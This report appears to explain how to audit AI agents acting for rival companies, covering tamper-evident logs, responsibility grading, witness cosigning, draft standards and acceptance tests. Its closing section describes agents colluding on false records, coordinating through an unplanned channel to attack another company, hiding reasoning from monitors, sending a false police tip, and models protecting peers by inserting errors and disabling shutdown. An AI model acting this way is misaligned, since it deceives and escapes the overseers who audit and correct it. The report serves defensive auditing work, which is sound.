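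Token-DiFR makes such a reply much harder to invent, because its text must also match the random choices. B must not control the seed, though, or it could try many seeds until the model produced the reply it wanted. An auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model, which is easy to get for open models but requires the developer's help for closed ones.

A mathematical proof of the whole calculation would avoid the need to trust a second copy, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that would need 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply.

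A match shows only that the declared model probably wrote the reply. If that model lies about a price, a faithful copy will repeat the lie. A mismatch is not evidence of bad intent, since a fault can also cause one. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### Audita: from evidence to responsibility

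Audita, by Du and Chen, compares an agent's conduct with rules that the parties registered in advance. It was designed mainly for groups of robots that take instructions from language models, but it can also audit text-only agents.

Each message contains its author, its content, citations to the messages it acts on, the effect it should have, and a signature over all of these. The parties also define the harm to investigate, such as "A lost more than 900". Audita then works in four steps:

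1. It sorts the evidence. Messages that pass every check are *certified*. Those that are present but fail a check are *suspect*, and those that another message or a receipt mentions but the record lacks are *missing*. Only certified messages can count against an agent.
2. It discards messages that had no effect on the harm. If the bank blocked a payment order, that order did not cause A's loss.
3. It looks for the smallest sets of messages without which the harm would not have happened, and tests each set by replaying the events without it.
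4. It checks whether each agent broke a registered rule. Audita finds an agent *culpable* only if the agent broke a rule and also helped cause the harm.

In the scenarios that Du and Chen tested, an agent's responsibility follows a simple formula:

`responsibility = 1 / number of messages in the smallest set that includes one of the agent's`

Suppose B and C each tell D to release the goods to the wrong customer, and either message would have been enough. Removing only one message wouldn't prevent the harm, so testing the messages one at a time would clear both agents. Removing both would prevent it, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. If D needed both messages, removing either would prevent the harm, and each agent's responsibility would be 1. These values add up to 2, so they can't be read as shares of the damages. A message that should have been sent but wasn't can also be a cause.

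If evidence is missing, Audita gives a range instead of a single grade. The range runs from the lowest to the highest grade consistent with the surviving evidence.

Du and Chen make three assumptions:

- Auditors can replay the agents' software exactly.
- Agents influence one another only through the recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although the key's owner may be malicious.

The assumption of exact replay excludes most hosted models. Audita can instead replay both versions of events repeatedly and compare how often the harm occurs, but this needs large samples. With 100 replays of each version and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires the measured fall in risk to exceed the chosen minimum by about 30 percentage points.

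### What Audita guarantees

Four of the theorems explain how far an auditor can rely on the result:

1. **An agent that followed its rules is never found culpable.** Other agents can accuse it, but only its own certified messages, or its failure to send a required one, can show that it broke a rule.
2. **Agents that shift blame leave evidence.** If their conduct makes a rule-following agent look more responsible, an auditor can identify the actions that did this by replaying events with the conduct the parties had declared as normal.
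3. **Deleting evidence cannot silently clear a guilty agent.** Deletion may lower the bottom of the agent's range, but the top never falls below the original grade. Audita also names the author of each missing message.
4. **No check based only on the record can clear every rule-following agent and also catch every harmful mistake.** An agent may follow all its rules and still give a wrong answer that causes harm. Clearing it misses the mistake, and convicting it punishes an agent that broke no rule.

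Culpability depends heavily on how the companies write the rules. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only the rules, the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An auditor must be able to check each rule from an agent's own messages and what the agent had received, so a vague rule such as "act in good faith" would be of little use. The third theorem also applies only after the log has sealed the entries, so a dishonest operator could drop a message before then.

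### How well Audita worked

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving maths problems and on simulated robot accidents. They measured how far each method's responsibility grades were from the correct ones, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
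| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, which divide credit by each agent's average contribution | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the correct maths answers did slightly better, at 0.159. But the comparison favours Audita because the "correct" grades use its own definition of responsibility, and perfect scores on the simulated accidents mainly show that the program applies that definition correctly. The judge was also an open model from 2024, and current models may do better. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita.

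Audita's advantage disappeared on 184 existing logs that it could not replay. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of them, while three kinds of model judge did so in 41.3% to 51.1%.

The most useful comparison may be of false accusations. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, whereas the model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

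Du and Chen also attacked the log. When they removed its signatures and seals, forged messages made an innocent agent look guilty in all 450 tests, but with these protections in place, the forgeries changed nothing. In another 450 tests, they deleted genuine evidence. Audita reported every deletion, and its range always included the correct grade.

### Framing an agent without forging anything

A dishonest agent can also frame another through its own behaviour. Suppose B decides to send D a false delivery address only if A accepts the quote. A accepts, B's message to D cites the acceptance, and every signature is valid. Without the acceptance, the goods would have arrived safely, so A is one of the causes.

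Du and Chen tested this attack and a subtler one, in which an attacker removes another cause that would have produced the harm anyway. The harm then depends on the innocent agent's action.

In all 600 simulated incidents, the attacks gave the innocent agent the highest possible responsibility grade. Audita identified the attacker's part in the framing each time and never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no rule. In another 330 tests, the attacker tried to shift the blame for the framing to a third agent and failed every time.

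Du and Chen built these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests show that the program does what the proofs predict, but not that it can resist every attack. They also ran the physical incidents only in a simulator, using a structure based on 42 public reports of robot accidents. They have not tested Audita on physical robots or in a working business.

### C's second payment

Suppose the rules require C to pay only once for each signed instruction from A and to log every payment. The bank's list and A's complete list of instructions have already shown that C paid twice on one instruction. To find out what went wrong inside C, an auditor can replay the reference harness with the model's recorded replies.

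| Result of the replay | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reference harness also pays twice, although the model asked for one payment | A bug in the declared software, such as a retry after a timeout | Look for the same fault in other runs |
| The reference harness pays once | C ran different software, or its log lacks an input | Compare the log with a ledger kept outside the harness |
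| The model asked for the second payment | A mistake, a planted instruction or misaligned behaviour | Check which model wrote the reply and what it had read |

In the first case, PeerReview alone would clear C, because C's software did exactly what the reference software does. The payment is a breach because it violates the rule against paying twice. C's company may still owe A the money, whether the cause was a bug or a misaligned model.

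Audita would not find C culpable based on the bank's statement alone, because it accepts only an agent's own certified conduct as evidence of a breach. This protects C if the bank's statement is false, but it could also let C avoid blame for a real breach. The gateway should therefore refuse to pay without a request signed by C, and should keep each request. A signed request with no matching instruction from A would then be evidence of the breach from C's own conduct. If an instruction planted in B's invoice led to the request, the invoice would also be a cause, and B would be culpable if the rules forbade such instructions.

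### B's accusation against A

B now claims that it told A about the price rise before A accepted, and that A ignored the message. Under PeerReview, B has to give the signed message to A's auditors, who pass it to A. If A already has the message, it resends its acknowledgement. If not, it can accept the message now, which ends the suspicion.

Neither answer proves B's claim. To prove it, B would need an acknowledgement that A signed before logging its acceptance, and B can't forge one. B also can't insert the price rise earlier in its own log without contradicting the commitments that A and D already hold.

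A therefore only has to reply to a false accusation, although B could waste A's time by making hundreds of them. The companies could limit the number of open complaints or charge for those that fail. They should not let an accusation alone block A's payments, or B could use complaints to stop a rival from trading.

### Proved, suspected or undecidable

An auditor can reach three verdicts on an accusation.

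| Verdict | When to give it | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Signed statements or complete outside records rule out every innocent explanation that the rules allow | B signed two different messages numbered 2 | Evidence that someone stole the key or that an outside record is wrong |
| Suspected | An agent has not answered a valid request, or a statistical test points to a fault | B has not acknowledged A's acceptance | An answer, or a more thorough test |
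| Undecidable | The records fit both guilt and innocence | D logged a shipment, but nobody else recorded it | A new record, such as the carrier's receipt |

A verdict of "proved" establishes that the agent committed the act but does not establish its motive. A poor Token-DiFR score should normally count only as grounds for suspicion, because unfamiliar hardware or a software fault could explain it.

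While an agent is under suspicion, the others can refuse new deals with it until it answers, as PeerReview recommends. They should not impose a permanent penalty unless the contract sets a deadline for answering and treats missing it as a breach.

If the verdict is undecidable, the auditor should say which record is missing and who was supposed to keep it. For example, if the contract required D to obtain a carrier's receipt, D's failure to produce one may be a breach even if nobody can show whether the goods left the warehouse.

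## Choosing a design and testing it before use

The four mechanisms in this table solve different problems, so a log may need more than one of them.

| | Merkle-tree log | Gossip | Witness cosigning | Byzantine replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Detects the removal of a logged entry, but misses an action nobody logged | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Prevents the removal of a logged entry, but misses an action nobody logged |
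| Reordering | Detects a later move, but misses an unfair first order | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Prevents a later move, but the first order can be unfair |
| Equivocation by the log operator | Misses it unless readers compare checkpoints | Detects it afterwards | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Fabrication | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Whom it trusts | A reader who kept an earlier checkpoint | An honest reader on each side of the fork, with a connection the operator doesn't control | Enough honest witnesses | More than two-thirds of the members |
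| Delay | About a millisecond per entry | Until the next comparison | Usually about half a second per checkpoint | 4 to 110 milliseconds on one computer, longer between cities |
| Main cost | A server, and someone to check it | Handling warnings | Finding independent witnesses | A full copy of the log for every member |
| If the assumption fails | The operator can rewrite history unnoticed | The fork stays hidden | Both sides of a fork have valid countersignatures | Conflicting entries can both become final, or the log stops |

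The delays for cosigning and replication come from the simulations and small tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, so real networks may be slower.

None of the four mechanisms detects C's unlogged payment or D's invented shipment, so every deployment first needs a second writer, such as a bank or a gateway.

### One company with many agents

A company that runs all its own agents mainly needs protection from those agents, their harnesses, intruders and dishonest staff. The cheapest adequate design has three parts:

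1. A gateway holds the credentials for payments, emails and other consequential actions. It records every request, including those it refuses.
2. A team that doesn't run the agents keeps the gateway's entries in a Merkle-tree log.
3. The log regularly sends its latest checkpoint to an outside timestamping service, so an administrator can't rewrite older entries unnoticed.

Byzantine replication would add little, because the same administrators would control every copy. If customers or regulators also have to rely on the log, the design must account for possible tampering by the company. The company should then add outside witnesses and let auditors see the bank's own records.

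A gateway need not slow the agents much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, they report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day would cause about 12 false alarms. Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain, which puts them at the top of Nian and colleagues' scale. But anyone who holds the signing key can rebuild the chain, so the company still needs the outside timestamps. The 8.3 milliseconds don't include time spent waiting for an outside party.

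Nian and colleagues argue that an audit has to establish what happened and in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the policy.

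Aegis records blocked calls and approvals, but it often identifies only the agent that made the call, not the agents that delegated the task. Where agents delegate work, the gateway should require each request to cite the instruction that prompted it.

### Several companies that distrust one another

A, B, C and D can't rely on records that only one of them controls. With so few parties, the cheapest adequate combination is:

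1. Each agent signs its entries and cites the hashes of the messages it acts on.
2. The bank and the carrier provide their own records of payments and shipments.
3. One of the companies, or a hosting firm, runs a single Merkle-tree log.
4. All four companies act as witnesses, and nobody accepts a checkpoint without all four countersignatures.

The last rule lets a single honest company prevent a fork, so A doesn't have to trust any of the others to prevent one.

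The disadvantage is that any company can stop the log by refusing to sign. B might do this if it expected the next entry to hurt its case. The contract should set a deadline for signing and require the companies to send their entries to an outside timestamping service if the log stops. Companies that trade continuously may prefer to pay for outside witnesses and require signatures from only some of them.

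Gossip between the agents would cost very little and could expose a fork if someone stole the witnesses' keys.

Byzantine replication is worth the extra work if the log must keep running after its operator fails or turns dishonest. But with four replicas it tolerates only one dishonest company, so B and C could break it by colluding.

### An open network

In an open network, anyone can create a thousand agents and make them look independent. This *Sybil attack* defeats any rule that counts identities. Suppose A has nine honest peers and an attacker registers 991 more. If A picks three peers at random to compare checkpoints with, the chance that all three belong to the attacker is about 97%. The attacker would also have well over the two-thirds majority that Byzantine replication requires.

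The adequate design that needs the fewest resources is a public Merkle-tree log with a fixed list of witnesses, each run by a known organisation. New agents can read the log and submit entries, but creating more identities doesn't give anyone more votes. A few trusted organisations should publish a default list, so that readers rely on the same witnesses. Browser makers play a similar role when they decide which certificate logs to accept.

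Second writers also need an established identity. A receipt from a known bank is much better evidence than one from a brand-new shop, because the agent's own operator may be running the shop.

Proof of misbehaviour has less effect in an open network because an exposed agent can return under a new name. The network could require an agent to pay a deposit before making large deals, and use that deposit to compensate victims. The deposit should exceed what the agent could gain before anyone stops it.

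If the participants can't agree on witnesses, they can use a public blockchain instead. It typically gives influence in proportion to computing power or money, so an attacker can't gain more of it just by creating identities.

### How much an agent can do before a fork shows

Suppose the operator signs a checkpoint every 10 seconds and readers compare checkpoints every 60 seconds. If the operator forks the log just after signing a checkpoint, the next one may be 10 seconds away, and the readers may not compare it for another 60. An agent that takes two actions a second can take about 140 in that time:

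`actions = 2 × (10 + 60) = 140`

If the fork starts at a random moment, the average is about 70. Both figures assume that the first comparison reveals the fork. Each comparison that misses it adds 120 actions.

| Checkpoints every | Comparisons every | Actions before the fork shows, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 140 |
| 1 second | 60 seconds | 122 |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 |
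| 1 second | 5 seconds | 12 |

With the original settings, more frequent comparisons help much more than more frequent checkpoints.

If all 140 actions were payments of 900, the total would be 126,000. The gateway can limit the loss by capping the total an agent may spend between successful comparisons. With a cap of 2,000, the agent could make only two such payments, however fast it worked.

Actions that nobody can easily reverse should wait until witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint that covers the relevant entries. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives a useful definition of a "material action", the kind that an agent must always log. It covers:

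- transfers of money or other value
- making, changing or ending a contract
- access to data that the law protects
- decisions that materially affect a person's rights or interests
- changes to an outside system that are hard to undo

Changes to signing keys, permissions and the list of witnesses should wait too, because the reliability of later entries depends on them. The agent can search, write drafts and ask for prices without waiting.

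For C's payment, the process would be:

1. C logs a signed request to pay, which cites A's instruction.
2. The operator immediately issues a checkpoint that covers both entries. If it kept to its usual schedule, C might have to wait 10 seconds.
3. The witnesses countersign the checkpoint.
4. The gateway checks the countersignatures and both inclusion proofs, then makes the payment and logs the result.

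The gateway has to enforce the wait because C could ignore it. A half-second wait on every action would double the working time of an agent that normally takes two actions a second. Applying it to one action in 20 would add only 5%.

### Keeping entries private

A shared log can reveal prices, customers' names and the instructions companies give their agents. Each company can instead keep the full text of its entries on its own systems and put only a hash of each entry in the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that works this way and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records.

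Sharif's format uses plain hashes, without the private random value that keeps people from guessing short entries. Sharif states that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the content, but a competitor who knew the other fields could try every price up to 100,000 within seconds. Emirdag's format has the same weakness.

Hashes also make the log harder to audit. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the record, no one can tell from the record whether an agent followed the rule, no matter how many other events the record includes. For example, an auditor can't check whether a payment stayed within a limit of 1,000 if the log contains only a hash of the amount. The companies could encrypt the amount, the payee and the approval so that only the auditor can read them. Alternatively, the sender and receiver could both keep the full text, so that neither can prevent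 an audit by losing its copy.

Even a log of hashes shows that something happened and when. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier can link one user's activity across many services, and that a list of earlier participants can reveal who worked on a task. They suggest using a different identifier for each service and hiding that list when a task passes to another organisation. Submitting entries in batches at fixed times would also make it harder to tell when a payment took place.

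Deletion is simplest if personal data never enters the log. The company can then delete the full text and the random value from its own storage without changing the tree. If the log holds encrypted text instead, the company can destroy the key, but someone may break the encryption years later.

Sharif's format handles deletion with a *tombstone*, which replaces the record but keeps its original hash so that the rest of the chain still verifies. The tombstone keeps the original signature too, but an auditor can't check it because the signed content is gone. A company could therefore hide an embarrassing record by deleting it and citing privacy. Someone other than the audited company should approve each deletion, and the contract should forbid deletions that affect an open dispute unless the law requires them.

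Deleted evidence is hard to replace. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote each part without a log. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, a separate agent-level score was only 22% to 24%. The method cannot show whether a payment took place.

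### Who signs and who can omit in current drafts

Several proposed standards could provide a starting point, but they differ on who signs the records and who could leave something out. *Agent Audit Trail* makes signatures optional and lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels. From the third level up, the format recommends an independent recorder but doesn't require one.

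Sharif published the first version in March 2026. The August revision requires high-risk systems to log a decision before they move money or change anything outside the system. However, the recorder itself marks whether it wrote the record before or after the action, and it could falsify that mark unless there is an outside timestamp or a gateway.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) has a governance platform both sign the entries and run the Merkle-tree log. The platform can omit entries, but the agent can't because it doesn't control the log. The five types of event that a log must accept concern an agent's identity, such as its creation or suspension, so C's payments might never be logged. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

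The published text also contains a circular requirement. An agent's identifier is the hash of a document that must include proof that the document was logged, but the log entry that the proof refers to must already contain the identifier.

Emirdag applies SCITT, the IETF's standard for public logs of signed statements, to agents. The company that runs an agent signs each record, and an independent custodian keeps the log. Emirdag suggests that gaps in the sequence numbers would reveal missing records, but they would not reveal a payment that C's company never numbered. The company also has up to 300 seconds after capturing a record to submit it, which is far longer than an agent should wait before making a payment.

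Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the logging among more parties. Users, agents and outside services each record their own part, and an independent auditing service signs the records and submits them to a public log. The bank's record would therefore reveal C's second payment even if C didn't report it.

| Draft | Who signs | Who can omit an action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif) | Optionally, the agent or an independent recorder | The agent, if it records itself; otherwise the recorder | Version of 19 August 2026, expires 19 February 2027 |
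| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | The governance platform | The platform, and it need not log ordinary actions at all | Version of 26 May 2026, expired 27 November 2026 |
| SCITT profile for agent execution (Emirdag) | The company running the agent; the custodian signs a receipt | The company, before it signs | Version of 13 April 2026, expired 15 October 2026 |
| Agent Auditing Architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | An independent auditing service | Each party for its own records, or the auditing service | Version of 7 September 2026, expires 11 March 2027 |

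All four are proposals by individuals, and none is an IETF standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz's division of roles best fits the four-company deal, but they leave the exact record formats to future work, so the companies would have to agree on their own for now.

Zhao also examines *AI Identity Management System*, a draft from an IETF working group that requires tamper-evident records. The draft's minimum fields omit important details of an action, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor with only those fields could not tell whether C paid the right company.

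### What Article 12 requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a system must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

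Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or witnesses. Hood describes it as requiring "cryptographically verifiable provenance", which goes beyond the text. An ordinary log that the company can edit might meet the wording of Article 12 and still be poor evidence in a dispute.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The new dates, in the amended *Article 113*, are:

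- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as machinery

Sharif's August draft still gives the old date and attributes the minimum storage period to Article 12, although the rule is in Article 19. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the minimum as six months for logs under the provider's control, unless other law provides otherwise. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, and financial rules may require several years.

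An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides who gets a loan probably would. Two standards for AI logging are close to completion. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in August 2026 and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval in September.

### An acceptance test

The companies should test the whole system on practice deals before trusting it with money. They have to set the rules first, because a team that has seen the results can adjust a rule to make an awkward case pass. Zhao recommends that each claim specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and how the auditor will reach a verdict. The companies should also set the permitted exceptions and the pass mark before the test.

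One team then runs the deals, plants faults in some of them and keeps a complete record of what really happened. A second team audits the deals without knowing which contain faults.

| Fault | How to plant it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Make C pay twice but log one payment, with the same amount and payee each time | The bank's list |
| Reordering | Put B's price rise ahead of an acceptance that it cites | The citations |
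| Fork | Show A and the auditor different logs, with as many dishonest witnesses as the design should tolerate | The remaining witnesses |
| Fabrication | Make D log a shipment that the carrier never collected | The carrier's record |
| Lost evidence | Delete an hour of the bank's records | The auditor should answer "undecidable" |

The clean deals should include honest problems, such as timeouts, repeated requests, crashes and inaccurate clocks. Otherwise, the test will underestimate false alarms.

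Zhao outlines a similar test but did not run it. It would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false accusations, and measure the time per check. The companies should also count misses separately for each type of fault, because an overall average can hide poor detection of one type.

In an example from Zhao's evaluation of a tool that looks for agents with too many permissions, one method scored 0.654 out of 1 overall. A rule that flagged everything scored only slightly lower, at 0.601. The method's scores on individual data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961.

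Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Dai and colleagues' script found no invented entries in 84 clean records, but that doesn't mean its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the records are independent, the probability of no false alarm in 84 records is (1 − *p*)⁸⁴. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 3.5%`

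A company that checked 1,000 records a day could therefore still face about 35 false alarms a day.

| Clean records with no false alarm | Highest rate still plausible | False alarms per 1,000 records at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 3.5% | 35 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

The real uncertainty may be greater if the records come from similar tasks or the same software. The false-alarm rate also matters more when faults are rare. If one deal in 1,000 has a fault and 1% of clean deals cause a false alarm, about 10 of every 11 alarms will be false, even if the system catches every fault.

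The same calculation applies to misses. If the auditors catch all 50 planted omissions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%. It could be higher against an agent that studies the rules, so another team should study them too and try to evade them. Forks and edited entries need a stricter standard. The cryptography should catch every case within the design's assumptions, so a single miss means the software or its setup is faulty.

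The companies should repeat the test whenever they change a model, a harness or the version of the log software. They should also fork the log during a practice run and count how many actions the agents take before the gateway stops them. With the original settings, an agent that takes two actions a second should stop after about 140. If the alarm only sends an email to an engineer who is asleep, the agent could take another 57,600 actions in eight hours. The gateway should therefore stop payments automatically when it receives proof of a fork.

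## What misaligned agents can still do when the log is sound

Suppose the four-company log passes its acceptance test. The operator can't fork it, nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, the bank's list matches C's entries, and the gateway stops payments when a check fails. A misaligned agent can still do harm in eight ways, most of which never cause a check to fail.

### When both parties agree on a lie

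A receipt is good evidence because the two parties to an action usually want different things. Suppose B charges A for an inspection of the goods, and D signs the inspection report. D's signature is evidence that the inspection happened, as long as D has no reason to lie for B. If B offers D a share of the fee, both can sign for an inspection that neither carried out. They can also agree not to log an action, such as a message in which B gives D confidential details about A's business. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's class of non-observable faults covers this case.

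An agent may help another misbehave without being bribed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Agents with separate tasks joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their instructions. They thought joining would be useful to the group, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". All of the agents came from one developer, which had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so this is weak evidence about agents from rival companies. It is still a reason not to assume that two agents have opposed interests because their owners do.

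The best partial answer is a record from someone outside the agreement. This is easier with money and goods because the totals have to balance. If D starts the day with 40 boxes, receives none and logs that it shipped five, it should have 35 in the evening. A person who counts 40 has found a false entry without any help from B or D.

This assumes that the action changes something an outsider can count, and that the outsider is honest. The invented inspection and the leaked details don't change any total. A would have to send its own inspector to catch the invented inspection, and it might never learn about the leak.

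### Influence outside the record

Audita assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. To measure the effect of breaking this assumption, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulated incidents off the record. This hid 0.157 of responsibility, which helped the guilty agents, but in 1,200 simulated cases Audita never assigned an agent more responsibility than it deserved.

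For this reason, Du and Chen would clear an agent only on the certified evidence, with a stated allowance for what that evidence may have missed. The allowance is hard to set outside a simulation, because the auditor of a real deal doesn't know how much of the coordination is missing. Du and Chen knew that 31% was missing because they had moved it themselves. Agents could also hide their most incriminating messages first, so 0.157 isn't an upper limit.

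The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can coordinate extensively through a channel nobody planned for. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages on a shared internal service meant for something else. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left there, but removing this one channel did not solve the problem. The first agents in the investigators' data started work at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages again.

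The four companies can reduce this risk by restricting and recording everything their agents share, including files, databases and outside websites. They can test the restrictions by giving one agent a unique, harmless phrase and searching the other agents' inputs for it. These measures assume that the companies know every service through which one agent can affect another, and OpenAI did not know this about its own systems.

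Agents can sometimes communicate secretly without a hidden channel, because a permitted message can have a second meaning that only its recipient understands, and the log will preserve the words without revealing that meaning.

### An accurate entry with a false reason

Suppose agent A logs that it chose supplier B because no other supplier could deliver by Friday. The log correctly records the order and when A placed it, but A may have chosen B for another reason.

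Auditors often look for an agent's reasons in the text its model writes while working through a problem. This text is less informative if the model can do the important reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models solved without working would take such students about 6 minutes.

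OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also get better at unwritten reasoning as their underlying networks get better at predicting text. Developers keep improving text prediction, so models' ability to reason without writing will probably keep growing.

Neither study measured how often agents give false reasons in ordinary work. Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about their plans to cheat. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. The companies should keep this text, as long as auditors don't treat it as a complete account.

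Some rules depend on written reasoning more than they seem to. In one of Du and Chen's tests, an agent solving a maths problem must give the answer its written working leads to. This rule catches an agent whose working and answer disagree, but it doesn't show that the working produced the answer, because a model could reach the answer first and then write working to match.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts behind it. Suppose agent A says it ordered from supplier B because B could deliver by Friday. The auditor would rerun A's model several times with the same inputs, except that another supplier now offers the same goods by Friday at a lower price. If A still chooses B in most of the runs, the delivery date probably wasn't the main reason. This test needs the same model and all of its original inputs, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way when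 someone is testing it.

The companies are safer with rules that don't depend on an agent's reasons. If the contract requires A to take the cheapest quote that meets the deadline, an auditor only has to compare the quotes.

### False statements about the physical world

D's invented shipment still passes every check on the log. D's signature ties D to the claim, but this helps only after someone discovers that the claim is false.

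Audita partly addresses this by comparing each message's stated effect with a record of what happened in the world. In Du and Chen's tests, a simulator provided this record, so it was always correct, but a real warehouse would have to rely on reports from its sensors, staff and agents, which may be wrong.

A false statement can also do harm outside the deal. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from this year in which agents acted against their developers' wishes. In one, agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department. A sound log would have shown what the agents sent and when, but the police would still have received the false tip.

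The companies can catch false entries by inspecting shipments at random, without checking every one. If D invents 5 of its 100 shipments and an inspector checks 20 at random, the inspector has a 68% chance of finding at least one fake. Raising that chance to 95% takes 45 checks.

These figures assume that D can't predict which shipments the inspector will choose, that the inspector can still check a shipment after it has left, and that the inspector never misses a false one. The inspector's report is itself a signed statement about the world, so it helps only if the inspector has no reason to lie for D. Sensors have a similar weakness, since a scale's reading can be correct even when the box holds bricks instead of the goods.

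### Permitted steps with a harmful total

Suppose each agent may pay up to 1,000 without asking anyone. Ten agents each pay 900 to B, for a total of 9,000. No agent has broken a rule, but A has spent far more than it can afford.

Du and Chen say that Audita doesn't cover harms that build up gradually, with no clear moment when they occur. The companies can create such a moment by capping the total at, say, 5,000. The sixth payment then takes the total past the cap, which gives an auditor an event to investigate.

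Even then, each agent bears only a small share of the responsibility. An auditor would have to remove five of the ten payments to bring the total below 5,000, so under Audita's formula each agent's responsibility is 1/5. If 100 agents each paid 90, the auditor would have to remove 45 payments, and each agent's responsibility would be 1/45. Du and Chen prove that an agent can't lower its responsibility grade by splitting its output into more messages, but spreading the work over more agents does lower it. Either way, none of the agents would be culpable unless a rule made them accountable for the total.

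Many small steps also slow the investigation. Audita takes about one second to search eight messages that might be causes, and each additional message doubles that time, so 20 messages would take more than an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. Simple arithmetic is enough to analyse ten identical payments, but it may not be enough for a harm made up of 30 different actions.

Agents can divide up a large project. In the Hugging Face incident, one coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with that coordinator. The agents' steps were not permitted, so the incident shows only that agents can organise this way.

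The gateway can stop the payments in this example if it totals all the agents' spending by payee and by the company that runs the agents. To do this, it needs a way to identify which company runs each agent, which conflicts with Kühlewind and Birkholz's suggestion that agents use a different identifier for each service to protect privacy. The gateway could resolve this conflict by keeping a private list of which identifiers belong to which company.

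A limit also works only if someone thought of it in advance. Total spending is an obvious thing to limit, but it is much harder to foresee that five requests for data, each harmless alone, would together reveal a trade secret.

### Auditors that favour other agents

The companies may use AI agents to check other agents, because no person could read everything the agents write. An agent acting as a witness has little opportunity to favour other agents if an ordinary program holds the signing key and checks the consistency proof. An auditing agent has much more opportunity, because it decides whether an entry is believable and an excuse is good enough.

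*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026) tested whether models would protect other models without being asked. Every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so at least some of the time. Some deliberately put errors in their answers, and others disabled the process for shutting a model down.

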